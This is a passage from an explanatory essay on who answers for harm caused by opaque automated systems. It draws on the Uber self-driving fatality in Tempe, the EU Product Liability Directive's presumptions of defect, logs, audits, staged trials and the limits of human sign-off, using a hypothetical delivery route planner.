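One remedy is to decide beforehand who will answer for harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, does this for the most serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information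 and computing power. A parcel company could likewise name the manager who decides whether its planner is fit for icy roads. That manager would understand the network no better than anyone else, but would have to justify using it.

### The backup driver in Tempe

When nobody has settled responsibility in advance, the person closest to the accident may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

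One of her cases is a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was testing a self-driving car with a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. At 45 miles an hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres away.

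The software tracked Herzberg but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency and relied on the backup driver to step in. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

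The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks badly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the board's chairman calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

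Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. Watching the road was her job, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. But other people had decided that the software would not brake in an emergency and that one person would watch the road alone, and she was the only one to face criminal charges.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault. By the time the accidents became public, after months of inquiry, investigators had already traced the error to the manufacturer.

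The dispatcher is more exposed to blame than those technicians. The company's records show that she approved the route, so anyone looking for a culprit for the accident will find her name first. If her screen showed 20 minutes for a road she knew took 35 in ice, and she had the authority to reject the route, she shares the responsibility. But if it showed only a line on a map and she had half an hour to approve 40 routes, or 45 seconds each, she had little control over the result. In that case, the managers who set the pace are more responsible than she is.

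### Proving a defect

The cyclist would probably claim from the van's insurer first. She could also claim from the vendor under product liability, where a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. This avoids Matthias's question of who deserves blame, but she still has to prove that she suffered damage, that the planner was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

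She can easily prove that her leg was broken, but not that the planner was defective. The 20 minutes may have come from the network, another company's map or a wrong figure entered at the depot. Even if the planner was defective, the driver might have gone too fast anyway. The evidence is on other people's computers, and even an expert with access to the network cannot read the reason for the 20 minutes in its parameters.

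*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is meant to make such claims easier. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. If the parcel company had developed the planner for its own use, it would count as the manufacturer.

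A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A planner whose routes are merely 10% too long would not normally be defective in this sense, but one that regularly sets dangerous driving times might be.

The cyclist first has to give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that the vendor may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds.

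The court must also presume some facts in her favour:

| If | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The planner breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The planner is defective and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | That the defect caused the damage |
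| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row was written for opaque systems. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and mentions claims in which the injured person would otherwise have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". The cyclist has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain what about the network causes it.

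Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the planner was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the accident. Many national courts would normally demand a much higher probability. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", but if it means more than 50%, the court could presume both facts. The chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so vendors will sometimes pay for accidents that their products probably did not cause. The directive justifies this on the grounds that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do.

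The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It might run the same version of the planner on that morning's data, show that it gives 35 minutes once someone corrects an error in the depot's records, and argue that the planner was not defective. The vendor doesn't need to understand the network's parameters to do this, but it must have kept that version.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available. The fact that nobody can read a network seems a weak basis for this defence, because testing can expose a defect without explaining it. If a test on icy roads would have revealed the impossible driving time, the defect was discoverable. But courts have not yet decided this under the new rules, and member states may restrict the defence for particular kinds of product.

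In Matthias's example, the lift's manufacturer could argue that the machine had changed itself after the sale. The new rules remove that excuse if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including a learning algorithm. The parents of the child hit by the robot dog could therefore claim compensation, provided that the dog's galloping counts as a defect.

The vendor cannot avoid liability to the cyclist by blaming the dispatcher either. A manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage, and a contract between the vendor and the parcel company cannot limit it. The vendor might still try to recover some of the compensation from the parcel company under national law.

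### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial loss, so the executive who missed his meeting would get nothing under it, nor would the courier for the missing €75 a week. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough for a claim by itself either, though other laws may cover it.

Some injured people will have to wait for the new rules to help them. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that only one member state, Hungary, had passed the necessary law and that ten had published drafts. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that products already on the market remain under the 1985 rules, so the two systems will run side by side. A planner sold in 2025 could still come under the new rules if an update or continued learning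 changes it substantially.

Britain is considering a similar change. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who claim under national fault-based rules, which can cover losses that product liability leaves out. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). People who rely on national fault rules therefore still have to show, case by case, who did something wrong and how it led to the harm.

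In October 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing. The Product Liability Directive may not help with the testing incidents, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither marketed the product nor put it into service.

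### Logs and investigations

Companies and governments also rely on safeguards that work without an explanation of the network's reasoning. The simplest is a log, which for the icy road could record the planner's version, the data it received, the route it returned, and when the dispatcher approved it. An investigator could then rerun the planner, changing one input at a time, to find out whether the map, the weather data or the network was the source of the 20 minutes.

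In Tempe, the recorded data established that the car had detected Herzberg in time for an attentive driver to react. The timeline did not explain why the software misclassified her, but it showed the NTSB where to look for failures in the design and in the supervision of drivers. METR likewise used records to reconstruct the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents.

A log contains only what somebody chose to measure. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, maintenance staff had left a valve in the wrong position, but the control room had no indicator connected to it. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generators. They inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Records can also become useless when the system changes. If the vendor retrains its planner every week and keeps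 only the latest version, nobody can rerun the version involved in the cyclist's accident.

An investigation can reveal more than a log because investigators can interview people and examine how a company is run. The NTSB recommended that American regulators require a safety assessment from companies that test self-driving cars on public roads, and that Arizona approve a company's plan for managing risks before granting a permit. But these recommendations came after someone had died, and an investigation of one accident cannot establish how often the same fault occurs without causing harm.

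### Small trials and outside audits

Staged deployment means using a system on a small scale first and expanding its use only if it does well. UPS found at its first full ORION site that it had to correct the data and train the drivers before results improved, and learning this at one site was much cheaper than learning it at hundreds.

Small trials are much worse at finding rare faults. If a planner sets a dangerous driving time on one round in 10,000, the fault will probably not appear in a month's trial at a depot with 40 vans a day, but across 100 such depots it will appear about every two and a half days. The company should keep monitoring the planner after the expansion and be able to return quickly to the old method. A trial can also endanger people who never agreed to take part, as Uber's did.

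An outside audit can reveal patterns that no single accident would. An auditor could give the planner the same round in dry, wet and icy weather and see whether the driving times change. But de Laat warns that testing a black box from the outside takes a lot of work and yields limited information. He would give oversight bodies full access to the training data, the model and its use, and argues that they must examine all three together. If the planner doesn't adjust for ice because its training records came from a warm region, auditors would find the failure through outside tests but would need the records to find its cause.

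Some American states have begun to regulate audits. Illinois has a 2026 audit law, and California has provided for a register of auditors. A legal duty can ensure that audits take place, and a register can help companies find an auditor and the public see who did the work. Neither guarantees that the auditor asked the right questions or had enough access to answer them.

Auditors may also examine the software but not the people who use it. Elish describes this problem in aviation, where an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Meeting the standard doesn't show that real pilots can take over well in that time, and if they can't, the resulting accident can look like pure human error. An audit of the planner alone would similarly miss that the dispatcher has 45 seconds for each route.

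### The person who signs off

Requiring a person to approve each decision means that somebody had a chance to stop it, but it is doubtful that people use that chance well. Elish cites studies in which pilots became less aware of what was happening as automation increased, and others in which skills declined when machines took over.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly a sudden handover can go. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the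 sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

This is one extreme case, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. It is still a good reason not to count on a pilot who rarely flies by hand to take over in an emergency. A dispatcher has more time to react than a pilot in a stall, but after two years of approving routes without planning any, she may no longer know how long an icy road takes to drive.

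Matthias adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow, as when one program controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. He also points out that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis by a cancer-detecting machine, nobody would need the machine.

Checking a route is easier, because a dispatcher doesn't have to plan it again to notice an impossible driving time. The software could flag every stretch where the planned time is shorter than any van has managed in similar weather. She could then spend her half hour on five doubtful routes, six minutes each, instead of 45 seconds on each of the 40. People have caught mistakes in some experiments with algorithmic advice and missed them in others, so the company would have to test how well this works at its own depot.

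The company could test her review by slipping known errors into the plans and removing any she misses before the vans leave. If she catches 10 out of 50, her review stops about one such error in five. After an accident, the company could not reasonably claim that her signature had made the route safe.
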